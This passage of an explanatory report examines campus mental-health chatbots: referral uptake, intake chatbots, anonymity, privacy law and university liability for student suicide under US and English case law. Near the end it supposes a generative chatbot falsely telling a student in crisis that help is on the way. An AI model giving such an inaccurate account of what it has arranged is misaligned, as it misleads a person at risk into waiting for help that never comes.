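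Some evidence supports phoning people. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes* (2025) followed people who had reported suicidal thoughts in a screening by Spring Health, a mental health company that serves employers. Those the crisis team contacted had 30% lower odds of reporting such thoughts again, even after the researchers adjusted for how much treatment they had. The paper's wording suggests that the comparison was not randomized, and people who pick up the phone may be readier to accept help than people who don't.

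### Whether people follow a chatbot's referral

Few people call a helpline when an app tells them to. Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* examined 19,950 users, of whom 1,038 had a crisis on the app within a year. Only 2.4% of those in crisis, about 25 people, chose to call a helpline, although the app repeatedly encouraged them to. Inside the app, 49.2% chose the safety plan and 46.6% chose a grounding exercise such as slow breathing.

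Wysa takes these figures as evidence that people in crisis need alternatives to a helpline. The company may be right, but it did not report what happened to the people who chose a safety plan, so the figures don't show whether the plans kept them safe. The 2.4% may also be too low, because the app would presumably miss calls made later from another phone. Even if the true figure were four times as high, nine in ten users in crisis would not have called.

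Many people who avoid crisis services already know about them. MDedge reports that among 63 young adults with suicidal thoughts who had never texted a crisis line, 84% had heard of such services. Their main reasons for not using one were that they didn't think it would help (46%), felt embarrassed (41%) or preferred to solve the problem alone (35%). Displaying the number again doesn't address these reasons.

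A chatbot can try to correct users' misconceptions about crisis services. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, using Koko, a peer-support app whose maker employed one of the researchers. Software identified posts that suggested a crisis. Some users received only the usual referrals, while others also received a short automated exercise that corrected common misconceptions. Several hours later, users who received the exercise were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. This increase is relative, so if 20 of every 100 users would have contacted a service anyway, about 25 would do so after the exercise. That is a worthwhile gain for a few minutes of text, though most people in this example would still not contact a service.

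Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, note that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms show them automatically. In the trial at 26 American colleges, fewer than a third of the students referred to campus care used any services. A chatbot that tells students to contact the counseling center will probably do no better unless it also books the appointment.

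### Triage, stepped care and the chatbot's place in it

Most distressed students need triage rather than emergency intervention. In stepped care, a student then starts with the least intensive help likely to work and moves to more intensive help if that fails. A student with mild exam worries might begin with a chatbot, then join a group, then see a counselor individually. A student with a suicide plan or signs of psychosis should skip the lower steps.

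A chatbot used as the first step of care needs a rule for when to move a student to a higher one. Suppose a student starts with a PHQ-9 score of 13 and repeats the questionnaire every two weeks. A center might offer an appointment if the score is still 10 or more after four weeks, and sooner if it rises by 5 points or the student asks for a person. Any answer above zero on the ninth question, about death or self-harm, would prompt a safety check the same day. The hardest case is a student who stops opening the app, since they may have recovered or given up. To find out, someone would have to write to the student, so the center needs an address.

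Software can also match the first step to the student. The prototype in *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* measured distress and suggested breathing exercises, self-help, peer support or a crisis line based on the result. Alongside uses a cruder signal, closing the chat and pointing to emergency lines if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours. This limits dependence and moves some students toward people, but it may also cut off a student who is having a bad night and doesn't intend to call anyone.

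A chatbot can also support students who are waiting for counseling or already in it. In EDUCAUSE's *How the University of the Western Cape Layers a Chatbot* (2026), Laetitia Permall, director of the university's student support center, calls Wysa a "holding space between sessions" and says therapists can assign homework in it. A center could also use repeated questionnaires to identify students in the queue who are getting worse and see them sooner. An automated email with a PHQ-9 attached could do the same, so this is a weak reason to buy a chatbot.

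### A chatbot as intake interviewer

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, has the most experience with AI intake. A chatbot called Limbic Access on local services' websites collects a person's contact details, symptoms, PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores and answers to other screening questions. It sends these to the patient's record, and a clinician reads them before the assessment. About 40% of the services use it, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), a report from NICE, which advises the English health service on new technology.

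*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht et al., 2023) compared 21,568 patients who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by phone, web form, doctor's referral or another route. All of them used the same provider's nine services between November 2021 and August 2022.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
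| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

A chatbot that only asks questions before treatment is unlikely to double the recovery rate. Patients were not randomized, those who chose the chatbot had somewhat milder problems, and the researchers could not adjust for age or other personal differences between the groups. Several of the researchers also worked for Limbic.

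In the study, about 3% of chatbot users gave only the minimum information, so their clinicians learned little in advance. Their assessments took 52.8 minutes, almost as long as those of patients referred in other ways, which suggests that the extra information shortens assessments. But 46.9% of these users recovered, compared with 27.4% of the other patients. About two-thirds of the difference in recovery between chatbot users and other patients therefore appears even without the information that was supposed to explain it. Only 153 of these users finished treatment, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that people who chose the chatbot were more likely to recover anyway.

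Some of the time savings also came from how the provider used the answers. It booked shorter assessments for people with milder symptoms and let patients choose a slot as soon as they finished the questionnaires, including the question about suicidal thoughts. A university could do both with an ordinary online form.

For a campus center, the savings would be welcome but small. If 930 students a year each needed 12.7 minutes less, the center would save

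930 × 12.7 / 60 = 197 hours

The center with ten full-time counselors described earlier has 240 clinical hours in a typical week, so the chatbot would save it less than one week of work a year. NICE doesn't expect any extra assessment appointments, because clinicians would use the time to talk to patients about their problems instead of going through forms. Patients would benefit from better conversations, but the queue wouldn't get shorter.

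NICE conditionally approved Limbic Access and a similar product, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, in July 2025, for three years while the companies collect better evidence. Limbic costs £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, and Wysa's product costs £1.39 to £3.90, plus £10,180 to set up. In NICE's *Committee discussion*, clinical experts objected to any system that turned people away without a clinical assessment, and the companies replied that theirs do not exclude anyone automatically. Experts also worried that an AI summary might emphasize some symptoms and leave out others, leading the clinician to the wrong diagnosis. The committee considered the risk low because a professional still makes the decision and people can refer themselves in other ways, protections a university would lose if it let a chatbot decide who gets an appointment.

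Intake chatbots may also bring in people who would not otherwise have asked for help, and each additional referral needs a clinician. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* describes a study of 129,400 patients in which referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the Limbic chatbot and 6% at similar services that did not. Referrals from ethnic minorities rose by 29% and from non-binary people by 179%. The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research, notes that the researchers carefully matched the services on referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times, and compared the chatbot only with services that already had an online form.

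### Anonymity against rescue

Anonymity may encourage students to talk about things they would otherwise hide, but it prevents anyone from finding them. How serious this conflict is depends on whether students want to hide their identity from the university or only to avoid talking to a person. *Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot* cites research in which patients felt more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information to a computer than to a person. That finding concerns the absence of a human listener, not anonymity. Patients who praised the "human-free" nature of Limbic had just given it their contact details. Similarly, participants in *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* said that self-referral gave them a sense of anonymity, though the service needed to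 know who they were to treat them.

Students might therefore remain largely open even if a university asks for their names. But NHS patients have already decided to seek treatment. A student who fears that a disclosure will reach a professor or a parent may refuse to use any chatbot that requires a login.

A made-up example gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose that 100 students at acute risk use a campus chatbot. If it is anonymous, 80 of them disclose their suicidal thoughts, and they behave like Wysa's users. If they have to give their names, only 40 disclose, but staff reach 70% of those:

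anonymous: 80 × 0.024 = 2 students call a helpline

identified: 40 × 0.70 = 28 students speak to someone

On these numbers, requiring names puts many more students in touch with a person, even though half of those who would have disclosed anonymously stay silent. Those 40 students would get no crisis help from the chatbot or the staff, and the identified chatbot would help about 20 students write a safety plan, compared with 39 for the anonymous one. The case for anonymity therefore depends on how much the chatbot itself helps in a crisis, and there is little evidence on that.

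The University of the Western Cape, near Cape Town, appears to offer both anonymous chatbot use and human help for high-risk cases. Its central support service has five full-time and three part-time counselors for more than 25,000 students. Since September 2023 it has given students and staff access to Wysa. EDUCAUSE reports that they open it with a QR code or link and can use a pseudonym, and that nobody can connect their conversations to their personal information. Yet Khan, Kayser and Madiba (2025), in *Enhancing student well-being and success through AI-driven mental-health support*, write that high-risk cases "are referred to institutional counsellors or external crisis services, ensuring human oversight". Kayser and Madiba work for the university. The paper also describes an automated triage function that escalates such cases to counselors, and a dashboard that shows only totals and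 cannot identify a student.

Both statements can be true if "referred" means that Wysa tells the student where to go. The student would then call the university's 24-hour care line or visit a counselor, and give a name at that point. This reading fits the company's statement that the program will prompt a user to seek emergency support "or alert care teams if integrated". An alert without a name would not help a counselor find the student. Madiba, the university's deputy vice-chancellor, has also written that Wysa was "successfully signposting" four cases to emergency helplines and 53 to employee assistance services.

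Those four cases may be people who followed the link. By April 2025 the university had 4,871 users. At Wysa's worldwide rates, about 253 of them would have a crisis in a year and about six would call a helpline. Madiba's figures may cover a different period, so this is only a plausibility check. Still, four cases is more consistent with signposting than with counselors pursuing every high-risk case.

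Alternatively, the chatbot may ask a student in danger for a phone number and pass it on with permission. The student would then remain anonymous until choosing otherwise. Khan and colleagues do not describe this step or explain how else a counselor would learn who had written. Without some way to identify the student, "human oversight" is too strong a phrase, because the humans become involved only after the student contacts them. A student who assumes that a counselor has already received the referral may wait for a call and not get one.

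Asking for a number at the moment of danger is still a sensible compromise for other universities. Another is to store names separately from chats and let an on-call clinician unlock a name only when a conversation meets a published standard of risk. This second approach would have helped Ana even if she had stopped replying, but the university could no longer honestly call the chatbot anonymous.

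### Which privacy law applies

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, does not cover most chatbots. Many users believe that it protects what they type. HIPAA applies to health insurers, health care providers that bill electronically, and companies that handle patient data for them. It does not cover all health information. A student who tells a personal ChatGPT account about panic attacks is usually protected only by the company's policies, general consumer-protection law and, in some states, a separate law on health data.

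The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers records that relate directly to a student and that a university receiving federal education funds, or a company acting for it, maintains. HIPAA's privacy rule excludes these records. It also excludes a campus counselor's treatment notes on students, which FERPA places in a separate category as long as only people involved in the treatment see them. State confidentiality laws and professional rules are then the main protections for the privacy of a counselor's notes.

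Transcripts from a chatbot that the university licenses, with students logged in by name, are probably education records under FERPA. Because no clinician wrote them, they are unlikely to qualify as treatment notes unless a clinician keeps them as part of a student's care. FERPA lets university officials see education records without the student's consent if the officials have a "legitimate educational interest", which each university defines for itself. A student's messages to a campus chatbot could therefore have weaker legal protection than a counselor's notes about the same problem. If the chats cannot be linked to anyone, FERPA probably doesn't apply, and the student depends on the chatbot company's promises.

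In a health or safety emergency, FERPA allows a university to share a student's information with anyone who needs it to protect the student or others, including parents and police. Not having Ana's name would hinder an American counselor trying to reach her at 2 a.m. much more than the privacy law would.

European law depends less on who holds the record. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and gives extra protection to data about health, whether a clinic or a wellness app collects it. A university needs a specific legal ground to process health data, most often the student's explicit consent. It must normally assess the risks before launching a chatbot. Students can ask for copies of their chats or, in many cases, have them erased. The United Kingdom has kept very similar rules. South African universities follow the Protection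 of Personal Information Act.

The GDPR still applies to student records that use codes instead of names if the university, or a company working for it, can match the codes to students. The regulation has an exception that allows the use of health data without consent to save someone's life, but it applies only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. It may not cover a student who is awake and refusing help. Staff might then rely on another ground in national law, such as the British provision for safeguarding people at risk. It would be simpler to tell students at sign-up exactly when someone will step in, as Alongside does when it explains what a counselor will see.

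### Who can read the transcripts, and for how long

A university's contract with the chatbot company usually matters more to students than which law applies. The contract can let the university see only totals, as at the University of the Western Cape, or give counselors access to flagged conversations. The company may also let its staff read chats for safety checks, and it may use chats to train its models unless the contract or a setting prevents this. A court can order either the company or the university to hand over the records it has kept. American federal courts protect confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist, but students can't count on the same protection for conversations with a chatbot.

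Students may care most about being able to delete what they wrote. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 American adults who already used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect them. The option to delete conversations or data increased their willingness to use a chatbot more than technical protections such as processing everything on the user's own device, which many found hard to understand. Requiring a second login step made participants feel safer but less willing to use the chatbot, because they didn't want to look for a code while upset. Participants also doubted that companies would delete everything.

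Deleting chat histories makes a crisis harder to detect. A chatbot that keeps no history cannot connect remarks that a student makes over several weeks, and Common Sense Media found that opening a new chat in the consumer apps could leave the program with no information about an earlier crisis. But keeping everything creates a large store of students' worst moments that somebody could leak, steal or subpoena. In Times Higher Education's *AI should support student services, not impersonate them* (2026), Michael Cowling and Joseph Crawford advise universities not to keep sensitive transcripts without clear consent and time limits. A university could keep the safety questions and answers that a counselor needs for follow-up and delete the rest after a few weeks.

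## What a university owes its students in law

If a student dies after telling a campus chatbot about a suicide plan, the family may sue the university for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The family must prove the usual four elements: the university owed the student a duty of care, it breached that duty, the student suffered harm, and the breach caused the harm (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2018). The leading American and English cases, none of which involved a chatbot, depended on what deans, tutors and counselors knew about the student.

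Ana, the imaginary student from earlier, told a chatbot at 2 a.m. that she was thinking about suicide, and in one version the alert went unread. If she died, a court would ask whether the university had a legal obligation to help her (duty) and whether leaving the alert unread was careless (breach). Her family would also have to show that a prompt call would probably have saved her (causation).

### Why universities contest duty

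Under American law, a person who did not create a danger generally has no duty to rescue someone else from it, even when the danger is suicide. The main exception is a special relationship, in which one party depends on the other for protection, as a prisoner depends on a jailer. Before the 1960s, colleges acted in place of parents and controlled much of students' lives. As students gained independence, courts in the 1970s and 1980s began treating colleges more like bystanders, according to the California Supreme Court in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018). Several courts have since recognized a special relationship between colleges and students, but only for certain dangers.

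Duty also matters because a judge decides whether it exists, while a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it, as the law firm Troutman's *Dissecting the Massachusetts Ruling Recognizing a Duty for Higher Education Institutions* explains. A university that wins on duty avoids a trial. In *Missing the Mark on Duty, Again. Regents v. Superior Court*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2015) objected when a lower California court ended the *Regents* case this way, because they thought the dispute was really about whether the university had been careful enough, which is a jury question.

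### What therapists owe

A therapist's duty to a client is stricter than a university's general duty to a student, and it comes from the standards of the profession. A psychiatrist, for example, must show the skill of an average qualified psychiatrist. The Massachusetts court left these duties unchanged for clinicians who work at universities, so a campus counselor owes a client more than a dean owes a student. This could matter when a counselor assigns chatbot exercises between sessions, as therapists at the University of the Western Cape can. If the client mentions suicide during an exercise, a court might ask whether a competent counselor would have checked the results.

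Therapists can also owe a duty to people their patients threaten. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents alleged that two months earlier he had told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he planned to kill her, and that campus police had briefly detained him and let him go. The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

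A chatbot is not a licensed therapist, so a threat typed to one does not obviously create a *Tarasoff* duty for anyone. A counselor who reads the threat might have to act on it, particularly if the student is a client. *Tarasoff* concerned violence against someone else, so whether a university must protect a student from suicide is a separate question. Massachusetts courts have answered it in the most detail.

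### Suicidal thoughts and suicide plans

Han Duy Nguyen, a 25-year-old graduate student at MIT, died by suicide in June 2009, shortly after a professor phoned him to criticize an email he had sent. His father sued MIT, two professors and an assistant dean. Two years before his death, Nguyen had told the dean about two suicide attempts, which took place more than a year before he came to MIT. He also told the dean that he often had suicidal thoughts but had no specific plan. He had turned down MIT's mental health services and saw at least nine private clinicians over three years.

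In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found MIT not liable for a student's suicide, but held that a university must take reasonable measures to protect a student if it has actual knowledge that the student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated plans or intentions to attempt suicide. Knowing that a student has suicidal thoughts is not enough, partly because such thoughts are common. The court cites a 2017 survey in which 10.3% of students had seriously considered suicide in the past year, which would be about 1,000 students at a university of 10,000.

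This duty is not hard to meet. The university follows its suicide prevention protocol. A university without one arranges clinical care or, if the student refuses care, informs the student's emergency contact. In an emergency, staff call the police or an ambulance. The duty can end when clinicians decide that the student is no longer at risk.

The court cites the Columbia scale, the suicide screen described earlier, as guidance on what counts as a stated plan or intention. The scale's fourth level is some intent to act without a specific plan, and its fifth is intent with a plan. A chatbot that asks students the Columbia questions and stores the answers therefore records almost exactly the information that creates a duty in Massachusetts. Dev, the imaginary student who mentions only lost sleep, missed classes and ignored friends, would not trigger the duty, because the court does not expect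 people without clinical training to detect intentions a student hasn't expressed.

In December 2022, a Massachusetts trial judge applied these rules to Harvard in the Superior Court's *Decision and Order on the Motion for Summary Judgment of the Defendants*. Luke Tang, a first-year student, told a psychologist at Harvard's health service in April 2015 that he had attempted suicide two weeks earlier. The next day, a Harvard social worker arranged for him to enter a psychiatric hospital and called his father. The hospital discharged him after a week, and Harvard required him to attend therapy to stay enrolled. He repeatedly told staff that he was no longer suicidal, but he died by suicide that September.

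The judge ruled that Tang's disclosure to the psychologist had created a duty for Harvard and that the university had met it within about a day. His later denials meant that no new duty arose. Holland & Knight (2023), a law firm, called this one of the few cases to apply *Nguyen*. The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. Troutman noted in 2018 that *Nguyen* itself departed from several earlier American decisions. In many states, it is unclear whether a university has any duty to prevent suicide.

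### Violence in class

*Regents* began when a UCLA student, Damon Thompson, stabbed his classmate Katherine Rosen during a chemistry lab. UCLA staff were already concerned about him and monitoring his behavior. The California Supreme Court held that universities must use reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class and other curricular activities, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether UCLA had failed to do so. In *Regents of the Univ. of Cal. v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Court of Appeal then let the case proceed, except for the claim against a UCLA psychologist.

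This duty concerns violence by others, so it does not directly help the family of a student who died by suicide. But California's test for knowledge is looser than Massachusetts's. The test is whether the university "was, or should have been, on notice" that a particular student was dangerous. If a student told a campus chatbot that he was going to attack his lab partner, the partner's lawyer could argue that the university should have known, even if nobody had read the message.

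Location may limit the duty too. In *Barlow v. State*, the Washington Supreme Court recognized a special relationship between universities and students but confined it to the campus and university activities. Courts would have to decide how to apply such a limit when a student uses a campus chatbot at home during summer break.

### Disability discrimination in England

Natasha Abrahart, a 20-year-old physics student at the University of Bristol, died by suicide in April 2018, on the day of a laboratory conference at which students presented their work in a 329-seat lecture theatre. She had depression and social anxiety disorder. The university had kept requiring oral assessments that she could not manage and had marked her down when she missed them. A county court found this to be disability discrimination and awarded £50,000, but it rejected the family's negligence claim because it found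 no relevant duty of care.

In the High Court of Justice's *University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (2024), Mr Justice Linden upheld the discrimination ruling but left open whether the university owed a duty of care in negligence. He thought the family's arguments were strong enough to hear. However, he said that the issue had potentially wide significance, that he was not confident the lawyers had argued it fully, and that the county court's findings of fact were too brief to settle it. In October 2023, another county court had found that a duty of care did arise in a case against the Royal Welsh College of Music and Drama. The law firm CMS writes in *University’s Duties towards Disabled Student* that the question awaits the Court of Appeal or a later case.

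Bereaved families, including Abrahart's parents, have campaigned for Parliament to create a statutory duty of care. When MPs debated a petition for one in June 2023, the government declined to legislate.

Discrimination law may already apply to some chatbot conversations. Under the Equality Act, a university can defend itself against one type of claim by proving that it did not know about a student's disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. Linden found that Bristol could no longer rely on this defense by mid-February 2018 at the latest. A university must make reasonable adjustments, such as replacing an oral exam with a written one, even if it does not know about the particular student's disability, although what it knows affects which adjustments are reasonable.

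If a student told a tutor every week that she was too frightened to speak in laboratory interviews, the university would have to look into it. If she told a campus chatbot instead, much would depend on what the university had promised. The case law Linden relied on balances the value of making inquiries against a disabled person's dignity and privacy, so a university that told students nobody would read their chats has a good reason for not reading them. It would have less of an excuse if the chatbot had sent a summary to disability services. Britain's equality regulator issued guidance to universities after the judgment (Bartels, 2024, *EHRC guidance on reasonable adjustments in higher education*).

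### A plan that nobody reads

In the first of four test cases, a student logs in to the university's chatbot under her own name and writes that she plans to kill herself on Friday. The company's server stores the message, but no person at the university sees it. In Massachusetts, her family would have to establish that the university had "actual knowledge" of her plan. They might argue as follows:

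1. A university knows what its staff learn in the course of their work.
2. A chatbot that the university provides to listen to distressed students is doing the work of its staff.
3. A chatbot that receives a clearly stated suicide plan has learned of it.
4. The university therefore knew about the plan and had a duty to act.

A university can know things only through people, but it may know something that most of its staff don't. In *Tang*, a disclosure to one psychologist was enough to give Harvard a duty. In *Nguyen*, the court likewise treated what the assistant dean knew as what MIT knew. But it did not assume that every employee shared this knowledge, and it found no duty to tell the two professors about Nguyen's mental health.

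Treating the chatbot as a member of staff is harder to justify. American agency law, which determines when one party acts for another, generally regards software as a tool. On this view, the university has received the student's message but no one has read it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer, but a company can be responsible for its chatbot's statements without knowing everything users tell it. The university could also point out that an outside company runs the chatbot.

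Comparing a campus chatbot to a mailbox has a weakness, because people don't expect a mailbox to answer, while the chatbot invites students to describe their distress and then responds. If a university replaced a receptionist with a chatbot, a student could tell it the same thing and lose the protection she would have had by telling the receptionist. Courts may be reluctant to let universities avoid a duty this way.

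Whether the chatbot has "learned" of the plan depends partly on how the software processed the message. If it only stored the words, the university has a record of the plan but hardly knows about it. If a classifier labeled the message as a suicide plan, the argument for knowledge is stronger, because the system picked the message out from thousands of others. The university could reply that most such labels are false alarms, as in the earlier example. But *Nguyen* requires a stated plan rather than an accurate prediction, and anyone who opened this message would find such a plan.

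The wording of *Nguyen* favors the university, because the court describes what "the university employee who learns" of a plan must do. The court's reasons support both sides. It limited the duty because nonclinicians can't be expected to detect hidden intentions, but this student stated hers plainly. It also wanted to respect students' privacy and keep universities' obligations realistic, which counts against making them responsible for every stored conversation. A Massachusetts court would probably reject the argument if the software only stored the student's message, but the outcome is hard to predict if the software flagged it.

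### An alert that waits all weekend

The university's position is weaker in the second case, where the chatbot flags the student's message at 6 p.m. on Friday and emails her name and words to the counseling center, but nobody opens the email until Monday. The university can still argue that no employee knew, but many judges would be unwilling to treat an unopened email as ignorance when the university chose to receive these alerts, set up an address for them and assigned particular people to read them. *Nguyen* does not settle the point.

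If the university did have a duty, the dispute would move to breach. The Massachusetts court cites a well-known formula from a 1947 case for weighing precautions. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Courts seldom put numbers into the formula, but the earlier example of a chatbot with 10,000 weekly users allows a rough attempt. Staff spent 122 hours a week on 244 alerts, of which 45 were for students at acute risk. Suppose that an hour of staff time costs $50, that one in 1,000 of the students at acute risk would die that week without help, that a call would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a life is worth $10 million:

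burden of reading alerts = 122 × $50 = $6,100

expected harm prevented = 45 × 0.001 × 0.1 × $10,000,000 = $45,000

On these made-up figures, leaving the alerts unread is careless, so the formula supports a requirement to read them. It does not support a requirement to read every conversation. At ten minutes per user, that would take about 1,670 hours and cost some $83,000 a week, and it could help only the five students the detector had missed, preventing about $5,000 of expected harm.

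The level of care the law requires may also depend on who receives the alert. A dean would owe the limited duty in *Nguyen*, while a counselor might have to meet professional standards, at least if the student is already a client.

Causation could still defeat the claim. If the student died an hour after writing the message, the university could argue that even a diligent reader would have been too late. If she died on Sunday night, her family could point to two days in which someone might have called. The chatbot's log would help them because it would show, to the minute, when she wrote each message and when someone first opened the alert.

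An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. In February 2018, an administrator at Bristol learned that Abrahart had attempted suicide but did not tell senior colleagues. The county court criticized the administrator for this, and Linden agreed that key people needed to know how serious the situation was. A chatbot alert that one employee opens and files away could leave a university in a similar position.

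### An anonymous chatbot

In the third case, the university offers a chatbot that does not ask for names, and a student tells it about a plan for suicide. The university might learn from a dashboard that one user was in danger that week. For a duty to arise here under *Nguyen*, the university must know of "a student's" plan, and it cannot take the measures the court describes, such as arranging care or calling an emergency contact, without knowing who the student is. The claim would probably fail even if a staff member had read the message.

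The family could argue that the university caused its own ignorance by choosing an anonymous product. The university could reasonably answer that some students will disclose suicidal thoughts only if nobody can identify them. The court in *Nguyen* gave great weight to students' privacy and capacity to seek help, so a judge in Massachusetts would probably accept anonymity as a reasonable choice. The university would still be wise to have the chatbot show a working crisis number, one of the few precautions that don't require identifying the student.

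This defense works only if the chatbot is really anonymous. If the company keeps students' phone numbers, or if students open the chatbot through their university accounts, someone may be able to find out who wrote a message. If a university employee reads a suicide plan and could identify the writer with a single request to the company, a court might well expect the employee to make that request.

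### ChatGPT on a university account

In the fourth case, a student uses ChatGPT through an account the university provides for coursework. While working on a lab report, he writes that he intends to kill himself. The university gets no alert because it bought ChatGPT as a tool for writing and coding. It may be able to retrieve the conversation, but that does not give it actual knowledge. This is the weakest of the four claims in Massachusetts, unless an employee sees the conversation.

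An employee might see the student's suicide plan for an unrelated reason. Suppose a professor suspects the student of cheating and the university retrieves his chats. If the investigator comes across the plan, an employee knows of it, and *Nguyen* applies just as it would if the student had told the investigator in person. A university that searches chat records for misconduct therefore needs a procedure for handling anything alarming it finds.

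In California, the special relationship in *Regents* covers activities that are part of the curriculum or closely related to teaching. Oddly, a chatbot for coursework fits this description better than a wellness app does, even though the university never meant the chatbot to deal with distress. One judge, Ming Chin, agreed that the duty applied in the classroom but declined to extend it to other curricular activities, partly because the case did not require it. *Regents* concerned violence, so a court would have to extend it to suicide before it could help this student's family.

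### Whether offering a chatbot creates a duty

A university can also acquire a duty by volunteering a service. American courts often follow a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Someone who takes on a service that they should recognize as necessary to protect another person must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk of it, or if the other person was harmed because of relying on the service. This rule doesn't require the university to have actually known of a suicide plan, so it may offer families a better argument than *Nguyen* does.

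Courts have rejected the argument for other kinds of support. In *Nguyen*, the court found no evidence that MIT's mental health services had increased the risk or that Nguyen had relied on them. In *Tang*, the family argued that Harvard had taken on a duty by requiring therapy. The Massachusetts Superior Court said that Harvard had made therapy a condition of enrollment and let Tang choose his own therapist, so it had not agreed to provide a service. The California Supreme Court did not decide the issue in *Regents*.

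Unlike Harvard's requirement, a campus chatbot is a service the university provides. Whether it is a service for students' protection depends on its features and on what the university tells students. A university promises very little by offering a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises and says it can't handle emergencies. It promises much more if the chatbot asks about suicide and then says a counselor will be in touch, and a student who believes this may decide not to call a crisis line. If nobody contacts her, she has been harmed by relying on the service, which is what the rule requires.

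A disclaimer at sign-up helps the university, but it may carry less weight than what the chatbot says when a student is in danger. A generative chatbot might tell a student that help is on the way when nobody has arranged any. Universities should test for this before launch, because a single false assurance could create the reliance that was missing in *Nguyen*.

Customary practice also affects what a university owes its students. In *Mullins v. Pine Manor College* (1983), a Massachusetts case about a student raped on campus, the court relied partly on the fact that colleges generally provide security and students and parents expect it. The judge in *Tang* found no similar expectation that colleges would guarantee individual mental health care indefinitely. If most universities offered chatbots with staff watching for crises, students might come to expect them, and it would be harder for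 a university to argue that it had promised nothing.

### Whether liability discourages universities from looking

If a duty depends on actual knowledge, a university can avoid it by choosing an anonymous chatbot, turning off alerts or telling the company not to share conversations. Universities have warned courts about perverse incentives for years, but usually about incentives to do too much rather than too little. Eighteen schools told the court in *Nguyen* that liability would make colleges overreact out of fear, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Mass. Court* (2018). UCLA argued that a duty would discourage colleges from offering mental health services and encourage them to expel students who seemed dangerous. In *Tang*, the judge feared that colleges might stop encouraging students to get therapy after a suicide attempt, or refuse to let them stay enrolled.

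The California Supreme Court accepted that a duty might give some schools a small incentive to exclude students or offer less treatment. But it noted that disability law limits how far they can go, and that public pressure had led colleges to improve their safety programs after the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech. It also cited research finding no evidence that *Tarasoff* had deterred patients from seeking therapy or speaking freely. That research concerned human therapists, though, and students may react differently to software that records every word and can send it to a stranger.

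In Massachusetts, universities' fear that knowing about a student's suicide risk will make them liable seems exaggerated. Harvard learned of Tang's suicide attempt and got him into a hospital within about a day. He later died, but Harvard won its case. A university that receives a clear warning and promptly arranges care has usually done what *Nguyen* requires, even if the student dies.

Deliberate ignorance also gives a university less legal protection than it might expect. In California, a university's liability can depend on what it should have known, at least about violence. In *Abrahart*, the county court did not let Bristol rely on a lack of information when it could have spoken to the student about her difficulties sooner. A university that turned off a chatbot's alerts to avoid liability might also have to explain to a jury any email that gave this reason.

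Turning on alerts that nobody reads outside office hours, as in Ana's case, is probably the riskiest arrangement. A university that can't staff alerts at night and on weekends would do better to turn them off then and have the chatbot display a plain notice that no one at the university will see the message, with a crisis number directly below.

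## Who else is liable, and where the law forbids AI therapy

If a student dies after confiding in a chatbot, the family might sue other parties as well as the university. A campus chatbot usually involves a company that trained the language model and a vendor that built a wellness product on it, and sometimes a counselor who recommended it. If the student started using ChatGPT on their own, the family will probably try to hold OpenAI liable. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides since October 2024. The best-known case has settled. In the others, the companies and families still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, which affects how much a family has to prove.

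### Defective products and careless professionals

Product liability makes a company pay for injuries that its defective products cause. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. A design defect is a fault in the product's plan, so every copy has it. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, considering what a safer design would have cost. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, as making the consumer-expectation argument against ChatGPT.

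A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew or should have known about. Suppose a campus chatbot asks Ana whether she is thinking about suicide, she says yes, and it goes back to discussing her coursework. Her family could call this a design defect, since displaying a crisis number costs almost nothing. If the vendor knew that its detector often missed indirect statements about suicide and told neither the students nor the university, the family could add a claim for failure to warn.

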